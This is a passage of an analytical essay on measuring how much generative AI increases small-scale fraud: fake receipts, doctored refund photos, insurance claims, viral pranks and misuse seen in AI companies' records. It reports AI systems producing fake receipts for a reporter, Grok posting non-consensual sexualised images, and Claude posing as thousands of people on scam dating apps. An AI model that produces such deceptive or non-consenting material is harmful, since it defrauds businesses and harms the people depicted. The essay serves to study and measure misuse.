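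Careless answers explain more. If respondents are as careless as in Pew's test, Emburse's American figure falls from 40% to about 27%. In the invented workforce of 20,000, that would be 5,400 people, and AppZen would still have caught fewer than 3% of them. It would have caught a third of offenders only if about 2% of workers had made a fake. In that case, nearly everyone who admitted to it in the surveys was answering carelessly or describing something else.

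AppZen's data on repeat offenders provides a rough check on how many fakes it missed. If it missed nearly all of them, it should rarely catch the same person twice. For example, if it caught 1% of fakes, an employee who submitted three would have a 3% chance of being caught at least once and a 0.03% chance of being caught more than once. Only about one in a hundred of the employees it caught would then be repeat offenders, but AppZen reports 41% for one company. Either it catches far more than 1% of fakes, or many of the people it catches submit dozens of fakes.

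However, the repeat rate makes AppZen's detection look better than it is. AppZen passes suspicious receipts to a second layer of checks, which looks for signs such as the same waiter's name on several of an employee's receipts, so once it has noticed one fake, it is more likely to find that employee's others. Employees who submitted one good fake and stopped may have escaped detection almost entirely.

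Both kinds of evidence are probably wrong, in opposite directions. AppZen's count is a minimum, but if the true figure were 40%, the detection rate would have to be so low that it would be hard to explain why so many people were caught more than once. In the paid online studies that Sehgal and colleagues examined, records instead showed more AI use than people admitted in a survey. Those records were the participants' own chatbot histories, which include uses that nobody caught, while an employer's records of fakes include only the detected ones.

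### Refund claims for damaged goods

Most figures on AI-altered photos in refund claims come from Forter, which sells fraud prevention to online retailers. Its chief executive, Michael Reitblat, told Wired that AI-doctored refund claims had increased by more than 15% worldwide since the start of 2025, according to Dataconomy's *Retailers struggle to spot AI doctored images in refund requests* (2025). In May 2026, Home of Direct Commerce's *80 per cent of retail fraud uses AI and returns abuse rising* (2026) reported from Forter's data that returns abuse as a whole had risen 15% in six months, and said AI-doctored images had driven it up.

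The two figures sound alike but could describe very different amounts of fraud. Suppose retailers receive 10,000 false refund claims, of which 200 include an AI-altered photo. A 15% rise in claims with altered photos would add 30 claims, while a 15% rise in all false claims would add 1,500. Neither article gives the number of claims behind the percentage, so we cannot tell how common AI-altered photos are or how much of the later rise they caused.

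The first rise is surprisingly small if it covers only images made with AI. Image generators improved greatly in 2025, and AI's share of AppZen's fake receipts went from nothing to at least 14% that year. Forter's count may include older kinds of photo editing, or shoppers may have been slower than office workers to take up the new tools. According to Digiday, fraud experts said that AI-made images were on the rise but still not the most popular method. An established alternative is to alter the return label so that an empty box appears to have reached the shop, which requires no photo of damage.

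Retail Gazette's *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and refund scams* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Forter called AI-made damage claims the fastest-growing form of return abuse. Such claims could still be rare, since a type of claim that goes from ten to twenty a month grows faster in percentage terms than one that goes from 1,000 to 1,500. Forter also said that more than 80% of fraud attacks on retailers now use AI, but that figure isn't limited to refunds and is weak evidence about shoppers who make a single false complaint.

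A single organised group could also produce a visible rise in refund fraud without any change in how many ordinary shoppers cheat. TechRadar's *AI image tools*, an article by Forter's chief marketing officer, describes a $1.5 million operation over Christmas 2025 that used AI-altered photos of damage. That is ten times the value of all the AI-made receipts in AppZen's count, and at $50 a claim it would amount to 30,000 claims. The article says that opportunistic shoppers are starting to use the same tools, but it doesn't separate their claims from those of organised groups.

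Practical Ecommerce's *AI Makes Refund Evidence Easier to Fake* cites an estimate of total refund fraud by the National Retail Federation, a trade association, and Happy Returns, which sells return services to retailers. They estimated that about 9% of the $849.9 billion in goods Americans returned in 2025 was fraudulent, or roughly $76 billion. A rounded figure of 9% could mean anything between 8.5% and 9.5%, a range of $8.5 billion. AI could therefore have added several billion dollars of fraud without changing the rounded figure, or almost none. Armando Roggio, who wrote the article, says he has seen no credible data on how much American refund fraud involves AI.

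Some measures of retail fraud improved while AI tools were spreading. Verifi's *The evolution of first-party misuse* reports that the fraud rate among merchants' orders fell from 3.4% to 3.0%, and suggests that better fraud management is the likely reason. Verifi is owned by Visa and sells services for handling payment disputes. The rate covers fraudulent orders, not refund claims, so it isn't evidence that fewer people are sending in fake photos. It shows that merchants' defences can improve enough to offset whatever AI adds, so a falling total could hide a real uplift.

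### Insurance claims

Insurers face the same problem when they accept a policyholder's photo as proof of damage. The Association of British Insurers estimated that 4% of household claims in 2000 were fraudulent, which provides a baseline from long before image generators. Insurers could compare a current figure with it only if they used the same definition of fraud and investigated claims just as thoroughly, since a higher percentage might otherwise only mean that they now look harder.

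The software company SAS and the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveyed fraud specialists in insurance and many other fields. In SAS's *Study*, 75% said that document forgery with generative AI had increased slightly or significantly over the past two years. These are impressions rather than counts, and respondents could report an increase even if such forgery had risen only slightly from almost nothing. According to ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026), 713 of the 77,392 members who received the survey, less than 1%, sent usable answers. Members who had recently dealt with an AI forgery may have been more inclined to reply. SAS also sells fraud-detection software.

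### A comparison that could isolate uplift

Companies could estimate uplift from their own records without having to identify which claims are false. They would count all claims of one kind, such as complaints about broken goods, before and after the release of a good image generator. Parcels should arrive broken at about the same rate each year. If complaints become more common soon after the release, and nothing else explains the rise, some of the additional ones are probably false.

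Other things do change, of course, such as couriers, refund policies and household finances. A second series helps to remove their influence, provided it comes from claims that need no image, such as reports that a parcel never arrived. Researchers call this a difference-in-differences design:

uplift = change in claims that need an image − change in claims that need none

Suppose an online shop received 12 damage claims with photos and eight reports of missing parcels per 1,000 orders in the year before the release, and 15 and nine in the year after. Reports of missing parcels rose by one, which serves as the estimate of how much damage claims would have risen without AI, so the uplift is two claims per 1,000 orders. With a million orders in each year, that is 2,000 additional claims, and chance alone would seldom shift the result by more than about 400. Large companies have enough data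 for this. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Damage Claims Trigger Retail Crackdown on Return Fraud* mentions an analysis of more than a million refund claims by Riskified, which sells fraud prevention to retailers.

The estimate of two assumes that both series would have grown by the same number without AI. If they would have grown by the same percentage instead, damage claims would have reached 13.5 and the uplift would be 1.5. Several years of data from before the release would help to show which assumption fits better.

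A bigger danger is that people switch from one kind of claim to the other. Suppose one cheat per 1,000 orders stops reporting a missing parcel and sends a fake photo of damage instead. Photo claims rise by one and missing-parcel claims fall by one, so the formula gives an uplift of two even though the number of false claims hasn't changed. A company can guard against this by checking whether the total of the two has risen. AI may also affect the claims that need no photo. Yofi's Shamir, quoted by Digiday, says that some customers use AI to fabricate police reports for parcels they claim were lost, which would make the estimate too low.

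Counting claims also misses any rise in their success rate, so a company would have to track the amounts it pays out too. Payouts per claim might rise because better fakes are getting through, or just because prices have gone up, which is another reason to compare the two series. Since people took up image generators gradually, the effect may build over many months. The longer it takes, the more likely it is that a new refund policy or a better detector will affect only one series.

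Insurers could compare car damage they assess from photos with damage that an engineer inspects in person. Expense claims allow a similar comparison between purchases that employees pay for themselves, where the receipt may be the only proof, and purchases on a company card, where the bank has its own record. If invented purchases are increasing, the first kind should grow faster than the second among employees whose travel and card rules haven't changed. AppZen could also run its current detector on stored receipts from before March 2025. This would rule out improvements in the detector as an explanation for the rise, though it would not show how many fakes the detector missed.

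## Usage records of the AI companies

An employer sees a fake receipt only if an employee submits it, but the company behind the chatbot can see the request to make it. The company's records also include fakes that people made out of curiosity and never used, and requests that the chatbot refused. In one malware case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the chatbot Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, and those refused requests would not appear in a victim's records.

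The AI company can't see whether the user attached the image to an expense claim, who received it, or whether anybody paid. Even large investigations have this limit. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, very likely run from Cambodia, whose staff used ChatGPT to translate messages, analyse accounts and write daily reports on their victims. This material suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify either figure. An employee who fakes a lunch receipt has no reason to give the chatbot even that much information. Usage records can therefore help estimate participation and attempts per person in the formula for harm, but hardly help with the success rate or the loss.

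### Why a request for a receipt is hard to read

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a realistic receipt for lunch at an Italian restaurant. The user may need a sample for an expense app they are designing or for training new accounts staff. They may have lost the real receipt, or the lunch may never have happened. The request could be worded identically in all four cases. If the user then asks for creases and a coffee stain, that looks more suspicious, but someone who trains auditors to spot fakes would want those details too.

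OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places requests that could be innocent or abusive, such as translation, code changes and website building, in a "gray zone". OpenAI deals with them by looking for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single exchanges. That works for a gang whose accounts send similar requests for months, but not for someone who makes two fake receipts a year, because two requests are too few to establish a pattern.

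A company could handle the ambiguity by publishing a range. For example, reviewers might find 300 requests for realistic, filled-in receipts in a sample of conversations. In 30 of them the user mentions a false claim, in 90 the user gives an innocent purpose, and in 180 the user gives no purpose. If the stated purposes are true, between 30 and 210 of the requests are attempts at fraud. The range is wide, but a large rise in both ends from one year to the next would probably mean that attempted fraud had risen, unless the company had gained many new users or changed how it labels requests.

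### Estimating how common a request is

A company can estimate how common a kind of request is by having a language model or other classifier label a random sample of conversations and asking people to check some of the labels. The main difficulty is that the requests are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

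Suppose that 200 out of a million sampled conversations are requests for a receipt to cheat with. The classifier catches 160 of them, or 80%, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000 conversations. It therefore flags about 1,160, nearly six times the true number. The correction for false alarms that applies to SAP Concur's flagged receipts would work here in principle, but a small error in the false alarm rate would make the estimate badly wrong. If the company believed the rate was 0.12% instead of 0.1%, its estimate would fall to zero.

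Human review helps a great deal with false alarms. If reviewers read 400 of the 1,160 flagged conversations, they should find about 55 real requests, which implies roughly 160 among all those flagged, give or take 40. Missed requests are harder to count because the 40 that the classifier missed are scattered among almost 999,000 unflagged conversations. Reviewers who read 10,000 of those would probably find none. The company could instead test the classifier on requests written by its staff, but real users may phrase theirs less openly. A looser classifier would miss fewer requests but give reviewers more false alarms to read.

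The reviewers will not always agree either. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's replies in mental health conversations were desirable, they agreed in 71% to 77% of cases. They were judging replies rather than users, but there is little reason to expect more agreement about why a user wanted a receipt.

### Rare behaviour that OpenAI has measured

Despite these problems, OpenAI published estimates in October 2025 of how many users show signs of mental distress. The Australian Psychological Society converted the first two percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users. The third number is calculated the same way.

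| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

For suicide, the percentage of users covers only explicit signs, while the percentage of messages also includes implicit ones. Some users appear in more than one row. OpenAI calls the figures its best current estimates and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve.

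Fake receipts could well be about as common as these signs. In the invented example, 10 million employees submit between 200,000 and 450,000 fakes a year. If they made every fake with a chatbot, and nobody made two in the same week, between 0.04% and 0.09% of the employees would make one in an average week. The share among all users would be lower, because many never file an expense claim, but a company that can measure 0.07% could still measure it.

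As of December 2026, no AI company seems to have published a comparable rate for petty fraud. One reason may be that distress is easier to recognise, since people in distress often describe what they feel, while someone who plans to cheat has a reason not to mention it. Companies also have less to gain from publishing a fraud rate. OpenAI released its distress figures when it announced that its updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer undesirable replies in such conversations.

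Even a rough rate would help settle the disagreement between surveys and employers' records. If 40% of American professional workers had made a fake receipt with AI by May 2026, as Emburse's survey suggests, at least 0.7% of them must have done so in an average week since the image generator came out 58 weeks earlier. If the true figure is 2%, which would fit AppZen's count much better, the weekly minimum is about 0.03%. An AI company would need to know roughly which of its users are American professional workers, and it would miss some requests that went to competitors, but a twentyfold difference should still be visible.

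A weekly rate doesn't show how many people take part over a year, because the same people may come back. If 0.1% of users ask for a fake receipt each week, the yearly share could be anywhere from 0.1%, if they are always the same people, to 5.2%, if they are different people every week. A company could find the yearly share by following accounts for a year, but that would measure participation, not how much AI adds to the misuse.

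### What usage studies report about deception

The most relevant usage study is Anthropic's education report of April 2025. Anthropic started with about a million Claude conversations by people with university email addresses and kept roughly 575,000 that were about academic work, according to Tulane University's *How Students Actually Use AI, When No One Is Watching*. In 47% of these conversations, students wanted an answer or a finished text with little back-and-forth. The Decoder lists some questionable examples, including requests to answer multiple-choice questions on machine learning and to reword marketing and business assignments to evade plagiarism detectors.

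Anthropic notes that many of the conversations in the 47% served legitimate purposes, such as explaining a concept or producing a study guide, so the figure is not a rate of cheating. The requests to get past plagiarism detectors are much closer to casual misuse because the user states the purpose, although a student could also want to protect their own writing from a false accusation. These requests appear in the accounts of the study only as examples, without a count. The sample was large enough to estimate how common they were. If one conversation in a thousand had been such a request, there would have been about 575, and chance would have moved the estimate by only about 8% in either direction.

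Computer science students made up 38.6% of the users in the study but 5.4% of American students, so even a count would have described an unusual group. In *Anthropic Education Report*, Downes calls the students early adopters and suspects that some were teachers, because some conversations look more like preparing a lesson than doing homework.

Anthropic did measure a sensitive use of Claude when it studied university teachers a few months later. In 48.9% of conversations about grading, teachers handed the whole task to Claude in ways that worried the researchers, according to Axios' *Educators are turning to AI, even for grading* (2025). The same method could have produced a figure for students who disguise copied work, but no later study seems to have provided one.

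OpenAI has released one figure about fraud in general, an October 2025 estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than others use it for scams. The ratio doesn't show how often people use ChatGPT for either purpose, since it would be the same with 3,000 checks and 1,000 scams as with 3 million and 1 million. OpenAI gives the estimate in a discussion of scam networks linked to organised crime, so it may not cover an employee who claims expenses for a lunch that never happened.

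### Threat reports and the cases they select

Both companies publish much more about organised misuse. Their threat reports describe accounts they have banned, who was probably behind them and what those people were trying to do. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers roughly 40 cases from the preceding months and lists only one under scams and fraud. In that case, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as over 4,700 people and talked to at least 25,000 users within two weeks.

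None of the roughly 40 cases concerns an unskilled person making small false claims. A few involve people working alone, but on a much larger scale. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce at least 1,500 fake political headlines, and a French-speaking hacker broke into the systems of at least 14 organisations.

Earlier editions are similar. The fraud cases in Anthropic's (2025) August report include an online shop for stolen card details, a romance-scam bot and synthetic-identity services. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Two of the seven case studies in OpenAI's February 2026 report are scams, both very likely from Cambodia, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network. OpenAI's June 2026 report and its latest, from October 2026, are about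 state-linked influence operations.

The cases that AI companies publish are a selected sample, so they don't show that ordinary users rarely cheat. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. The way cases come to a company's attention also favours large operations. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, they come from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead on the Cambodian network that OpenAI described in July 2026, and OpenAI gave Anthropic a tip about political posts in Kenya. Nobody sends such tips about small cases, such as a single lunch receipt. The ACFE's fraud cases have the same bias towards large operations.

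Forged documents appear in the reports only because investigators were looking into a larger operation. OpenAI's investigators found that the network WhatsApp pointed out had generated passports, legal notices and confirmations of share purchases. An employee can use the same image generator to forge a receipt, but investigators would have no similar reason to look at that employee's account.

Selection also affects what we can learn about uplift from the reports. Anthropic defines the term much as it is used here and judges it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. In October 2025, OpenAI found that the groups it had banned were mostly adding AI to methods they already used, and that its models had given the hackers among them no new capabilities. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that lone hackers could run campaigns that had needed a skilled team a year earlier. Neither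 finding transfers easily to fake receipts, because a scam gang already has scripts, staff and translators, while an employee who fakes a receipt may have had no way of making one before.

### Where the records run out

Privacy limits what a company can learn even from its own records. Anthropic produced the education study with Clio, a system that strips out personal content and reports only patterns across many conversations. With such a system, a company could publish a rate for fake receipts, but it couldn't trace a particular receipt to an employer to see whether the employer paid it. A study like the one by Sehgal and colleagues could get around this by asking employees to consent to sharing their chat histories and expense claims, though people who had cheated might be the least willing to take part.

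When someone uses several AI tools, each company sees only part of the evidence. The dating apps used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies to human staff, and an image editor for profile pictures. Anthropic found that its own part looked like an ordinary role-play service and that no single exchange revealed the deception. Similarly, an employee might ask one chatbot what a hotel bill in Lisbon normally includes and another to draw one, so the first company would see only what looked like a traveller's question. But using several tools can also inflate the count. Someone who gets two refusals before a third chatbot complies would appear in three companies' records, and adding up their totals would count that person three times.

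Some requests leave no central record because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where its developer can't see what they ask for. Anthropic describes a surveillance system in Mali that a consultant designed with Claude's help. The system ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account didn't shut it down. Most people who want one fake receipt probably won't install a model while an ordinary chatbot will draw it for them. But if the large companies refused more of these requests, some users would move to open models or to websites built on them. The companies would then record fewer requests for fake receipts, even if employers still received just as many.

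## Case reports and the spread of tricks on social media

A report of a single case can cover a deception from the order to the refund, and sometimes to the punishment, unlike the records of employers or AI companies.

### Refund cases

In November 2025, a customer in southern China bought eight live crabs online and said the next day that six had arrived dead. The seller, Gao, refunded 195 yuan ($27) after seeing photos and videos. Gao then noticed that the crabs' legs were unusually stiff, and that one video showed two males and four females while another showed three of each, Li reports in *Police punish shopper after AI video used in fake crab claim* (2025). Police in Guangzhou found that the buyer had made a synthetic video on a phone. They detained the buyer for eight days and recovered the money.

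The American bedding company Boll & Branch caught a similar attempt before paying. According to Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* (2026), a shopper sent photos of sheets that had supposedly arrived torn. The chief executive, Scott Tannen, noticed that the rip didn't look like frayed cotton and that one image carried an AI watermark. Staff asked the customer to show the damage on a video call and never heard back. A review of recent complaints found a handful of other suspicious images, and Tannen thinks some fakes probably got through. Bogg, which makes plastic tote bags, sees such photos only a couple of times a month.

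In October 2026, a Dubai café called Taho Avenue posted a customer's photo of spilled drinks on Instagram. The customer had ordered boba, but the photo seemed to show sago, and the writing on the cup sleeves was wrong, as Husain reports in *Dubai Café Exposes AI-Generated Photo Used in Fraudulent Food Delivery Refund Claim*. The evidence that the photo was fake comes only from the café. It later deleted the post and said the delivery platform Talabat was working to resolve the matter.

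Many such cases never reach the police. China Daily (2025) describes a family citrus shop that refunded several claims for rotten fruit before the owner's daughter noticed traces of a watermark on one photo. The platform said it couldn't tell whether the images were AI-made. The orders totaled less than 1,000 yuan ($142), too little for a fraud case. Another seller won an appeal over a 50-yuan toy only after his story attracted attention on social media.

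Disproving a false refund claim can cost far more than paying it. A durian seller spent over 5,000 yuan to disprove a claim for 190.71 yuan, and twice made a 1,600-kilometre round trip to look for evidence near the buyer's home. City News Service's *Seller Drives 1,600km Over US$28 Dispute, Sparking 'Refund-Only' Abuse Debate* (2026) reports that the buyer fabricated photos of mould, but doesn't specify whether the buyer used AI.

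False refund claims can also reach a large scale without AI. A teenager in Shanghai made 11,900 of them through a loophole in a cosmetics platform's refund policy and gained about 4 million yuan, according to Lu in *China teen makes fraudulent returns on cosmetics platform, profiting US$570,000 from resale*. That is about 336 yuan per claim, more than the crab buyer got. The weakness was in the refund rules, so fixing only the image checks would have left it open.

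### What merchants and platform workers say

The interviews by Zhang and colleagues cover 17 people with experience on the merchants' side and 13 on the platforms' side, one of whom had worked on both. They describe fraud at four stages:

- Before shipping, groups with many accounts exploit discounts, and AI can help to make the accounts look like real people.
- In a dispute, buyers send fake photos of damage or forged messages in which the merchant seems to agree to a refund.
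- During a return, buyers get their money before the merchant has inspected the goods, or send back something else.
- In their messages, buyers threaten bad reviews or complaints to regulators unless the merchant pays.

The second stage is the closest to casual misuse, and it depends heavily on refunds without returns. Chinese platforms introduced these because shipping back cheap or perishable goods can cost more than the goods are worth. When the buyer keeps the item, the photo may be the only evidence of damage. One platform worker said that claims for up to 20 yuan were basically approved automatically. A fruit seller who earns about one yuan on an order has little reason to contest such a claim. Of the 17 people on the merchants' side, 12 complained that collecting evidence was a disproportionate burden.

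NDTV's *Chinese Consumers Use AI To Fake Damaged Goods And Claim Refunds* reports that platforms dropped the "refund only" option in April 2025, though Li describes them as still scaling it back in December. Either way, the policy was changing within weeks of the release of OpenAI's image generator. Comparing Chinese refund claims before and after that spring would therefore mix the effect of stricter refund rules, which should reduce false claims, with that of better image generation, which makes them easier.

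Zhang and colleagues argue that refund fraud is becoming organised. The clearest evidence for this is that groups maintain warehouses and register accounts with grey-market phone numbers, but these groups mainly exploit discounts and shipping subsidies, which doesn't require AI images. The evidence on fake photos consists mostly of separate refund claims, although one merchant found the same manipulated photo in claims against four shops. Another merchant described the opposite trend, in which "everyone can just give an instruction" and more people join in.

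Both trends could be real. To see which matters more, platforms could look for reused photos and shared delivery addresses across shops. If most fake photos were linked in these ways, the argument about organised operations would be much stronger.

### Why cases don't add up to a rate

Sellers caught most of these fakes because the forger made a visible mistake, such as leaving a watermark or drawing the wrong dessert. Better fakes produce no case, so reported cases make AI fakes look clumsier than they are. The number of cases, like the number of fakes that auditors catch, can fall just because the fakes have improved.

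Sources disagree about how common AI fakes are in refund fraud. China Daily cites a Legal Daily report that refund claims using AI fakes are common, but also quotes the law professor Zhao Jingwu, who considers such claims rare so far. Neither gives a count.

Incident databases gather cases systematically, but mostly from the news. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs one of the largest. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, software groups articles about the same event, and language models then select the events that involve harm from AI. Of about 1,000 AI-related events a day, around ten become entries. The OECD acknowledges that the entries are probably only a subset of all incidents.

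An entry can cover one act or thousands. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used for E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (July 2025) is about consumers in general, and entries with similar titles followed in November 2025 and May 2026. It is impossible to tell from these three entries whether the number of false claims rose or fell over that time.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain that a raw incident count combines how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. In their example on chatbots and self-harm, 12 matching entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. They also list six filters that a harm must pass to enter a database. Someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and the report must then be picked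 up by the database and judged within scope. If half of all cases passed each filter, only one in 64 would be included. Casual misuse is probably included much less often, because Mengesha and colleagues give slow, diffuse harms a low chance of inclusion.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that people may hide unauthorised AI use at school or work, so reports can be few even where the practice is common. Reporting also depends on who collects the reports. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that a single prolific contributor often supplies many of the reports on an incident and may stop when they run out of time.

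Growth in an incident database is also hard to interpret. Incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, but Time attributes part of the rise to more media coverage. Press attention also shifts between subjects, as the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) shows by sorting reports into 14 themes. If no stories about fake refund photos appear in a given month, the reason may only be that journalists were covering other subjects.

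Mengesha and colleagues would rather give no estimate than one whose plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The range for fake receipts is close to that limit, because the rates at which SAP Concur and Expensify flag them differ by a factor of 100.

### How fake receipts became news

Case reports also show how people learn of a trick. Within days of the image generator's release in March 2025, people on X were posting fake receipts they had made with it. One of them, quoted by Daily Dot, argued that too many real-world checks relied on images as proof and wrote, "That era is over." TechSpot reported that another user had replied with a more realistic version by 29 March. These posts may have taught others the trick, though they also warned people who check receipts.

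For Axios' *Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool* (2025), a reporter then asked ChatGPT for a café receipt. The first result was unconvincing, but it improved after further instructions. ChatGPT also produced a fake job document but refused to copy a driving licence. OpenAI told Axios that it wanted to give users "as much creative freedom as possible" and took action against images that broke its rules. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now really good at faking receipts*, OpenAI also said that hidden data marks the images as AI-made, and suggested that fake receipts could help teach financial literacy.

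The researchers and security companies that Axios spoke to had not yet seen a clear case of fraud with the new tool. AppZen was catching AI-made receipts within months, but the posts can't explain all of them, because the tool and the news about it arrived in the same week and some employees would have discovered the trick for themselves.

### The "AI homeless man" prank

In autumn 2025, a prank spread on TikTok in which people, often teenagers, sent a parent or friend an AI-made picture of a strange man in their home. Many filmed the reaction and posted it, gaining attention rather than money. The deception was small and needed no skill, but some of the people it fooled called the police.

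The published police figures are very small. Police1 reports two emergency calls in early October in Round Rock, Texas, and NDTV reports one in Dorset, England, where police sent officers who might have been needed elsewhere. *Police departments issue warnings on AI 'homeless man' prank* (Najib, 2025) reports that departments in Michigan, New York and Wisconsin also issued warnings.

Three calls are weak evidence of how many people tried the prank. Each became public only because the recipient believed the picture and phoned the police before learning the truth, and the police then recognised the prank and told the press. The OECD monitor is no better as a count, because it has one entry for the prank in the United States and Britain and another for Ireland. Police forces could at least count the calls by searching their logs for reports of intruders that turned out to be AI images.

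### Counting the images made with Grok

In a much graver case, around the start of January 2026, users of X asked its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images, often by undressing real people in photos without their consent. Grok posted the images as public replies, so outside researchers could sample them.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. It judged 65% of the sample to be sexualised, which implies about 3 million of all the images posted, and estimated that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children. The sampling error on the 3 million is only about 30,000 in either direction. The error on the 23,000 is proportionally larger, about 20%, because that estimate is based on roughly 100 images in the sample.

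The definition of what is counted affects these estimates more than chance does. The New York Times counted only sexualised images of women and arrived at about 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days. It also had a baseline of about 312,000 images of all kinds that Grok posted in the previous nine days. Neither figure is a count of people undressed without consent, since some images showed invented people and some real people appeared in many images.

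Nobody outside OpenAI could do the same for fake receipts, because ChatGPT shows an image only to the person who asked for it. The fake receipts people post on X are mostly demonstrations, and someone who plans to claim money with one has good reason not to post it.

### From posts to attempts

Researchers have to track the spread of private deceptions indirectly. They can count posts about a trick, views of those posts, searches for how to do it, and attempts. Each measure is closer to the harm than the one before it, and usually harder to observe.

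View counts are a poor measure of how many people try a trick. One person may watch a video five times, and many viewers are amused, worried or professionally interested in stopping the trick. Suppose videos about fake receipts get 5 million views from 2 million people, of whom 200,000 file expense claims. The same 5 million views could mean 2,000 new forgers if 1% of those claimants try the trick, or 200 if 0.1% do. View counts also leave out some people who try the trick after hearing about it from a colleague.

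Searches are a better sign of interest because people have to type something. Search records also cover the years before chatbots, when people were already looking for fake receipt templates. But searches also rise after press coverage, partly because employers and journalists are curious. A more convincing sign would be a rise in searches in one region followed by a rise in false claims there, with no such rise in regions where the trick had not yet spread.

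The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969 to forecast sales of new products, describes how such a spread develops over time:

new adopters = (p + q × adopted share) × those remaining

Here an adopter is someone who has tried the trick at least once. The coefficient p is the chance in each period that a person first tries the trick because of an outside influence, such as a news article. The coefficient q measures how strongly earlier adopters influence the rest.

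Suppose that 100,000 employees would fake a receipt if they learned how easy it was, and that p is 0.01 and q is 0.4 per month. Nobody has done it at the start, so the first month produces 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 new forgers. By the second month, 1% have done it and 99,000 people remain, so there are (0.01 + 0.4 × 0.01) × 99,000 = 1,386 new forgers. The table compares this with a pool of a million people and a p of 0.001, which also produces 1,000 forgers in the first month.

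| Month | New forgers, pool of 100,000 | New forgers, pool of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 2,600 | 2,700 |
| 8 | 7,400 | 10,200 |
| 11 | 10,500 | 25,900 |
| 12 | 10,200 | 34,600 |

After four months, the two totals differ by less than 3%. After a year, the smaller pool has produced about 68,000 forgers and its growth has passed its peak, while the larger has produced about 127,000 and its growth is still accelerating. Early growth is therefore a poor guide to how many people will eventually take part, and a forecast from the first few months of data is mostly a guess about the size of the pool.

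The model is also incomplete because it counts people rather than fakes and assumes that everyone in the pool eventually tries the trick, even if employers improve their checks. Imitation may also vary with the type of deception. Pranksters film what they do, which spreads the idea to others, whereas employees who fake receipts usually keep quiet. That would make q lower for receipts, and the spread would depend more on the press and on a few people who boast.

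### When warnings teach the trick

A warning can raise p by telling people about a trick they had not heard of. The Police1 article about the prank names the apps people use and gives a sample instruction. Advice to sellers can have a similar effect. In China Daily, Zhao explains which kinds of video current AI handles badly so that merchants can ask for them, but dishonest buyers can read the article too.

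Warnings may still be worthwhile if they help the people being pranked. Suppose that without a warning there would be 100 pranks, 20 of which would lead to emergency calls. A warning leads to 50 more pranks but makes parents more suspicious, so only one prank in ten results in a call. Pranks rise to 150, but calls fall to 15. Police forces could test this by issuing warnings in some districts a few weeks earlier than in others and comparing the number of calls.

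### Two viral tricks without AI

For two earlier tricks, insurers and a bank recorded what people did, so the evidence goes beyond view counts. The first was a way to steal certain Kia and Hyundai cars that lacked an electronic immobiliser, a standard anti-theft device. Thefts surged in Milwaukee in 2021 and across the United States in 2022, as videos of the method spread on TikTok and other sites. According to the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research body, theft claims for the two makes rose more than tenfold between the first half of 2020 and the first half of 2023, to about 11 per 1,000 insured vehicles a year. The rate for other makes hardly changed. In February 2023, the American road safety regulator linked the thefts to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths.

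The Kia thefts are strong evidence that information alone can create a great deal of crime. The cars had been on the road for years before the thefts took off, and there was no similar tenfold rise in thefts of other makes. With fake receipts, by contrast, the tool and the knowledge of how to misuse it spread together. The Kia case also suggests that a trick can keep spreading for years while millions of vulnerable cars remain in use.

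The second trick lasted only days. In late August 2024, posts on TikTok and X presented an old kind of cheque fraud as a "glitch" at the American bank Chase that gave customers free money. Some people may not have realised they were committing fraud. The bank quickly closed the loophole, and in October it began suing customers, one of whom allegedly owed more than $290,000. CNBC reported that the bank was investigating thousands of possible cases. Even 8,000 cases would be only about one for every 10,000 of its roughly 80 million consumer customers.

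The outcomes differed in large part because Chase could respond more easily than the carmakers. Chase could change its own systems at once and knew who had deposited bad cheques, while the carmakers had to fix vehicles that belonged to other people. Expense fraud falls in between, because an employer knows who filed each claim but may never notice that the receipt is false. The cheque fraud and car thefts also produced good data, because banks see when cheques bounce and car owners notice and report thefts.

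### Talk about AI on a darknet forum

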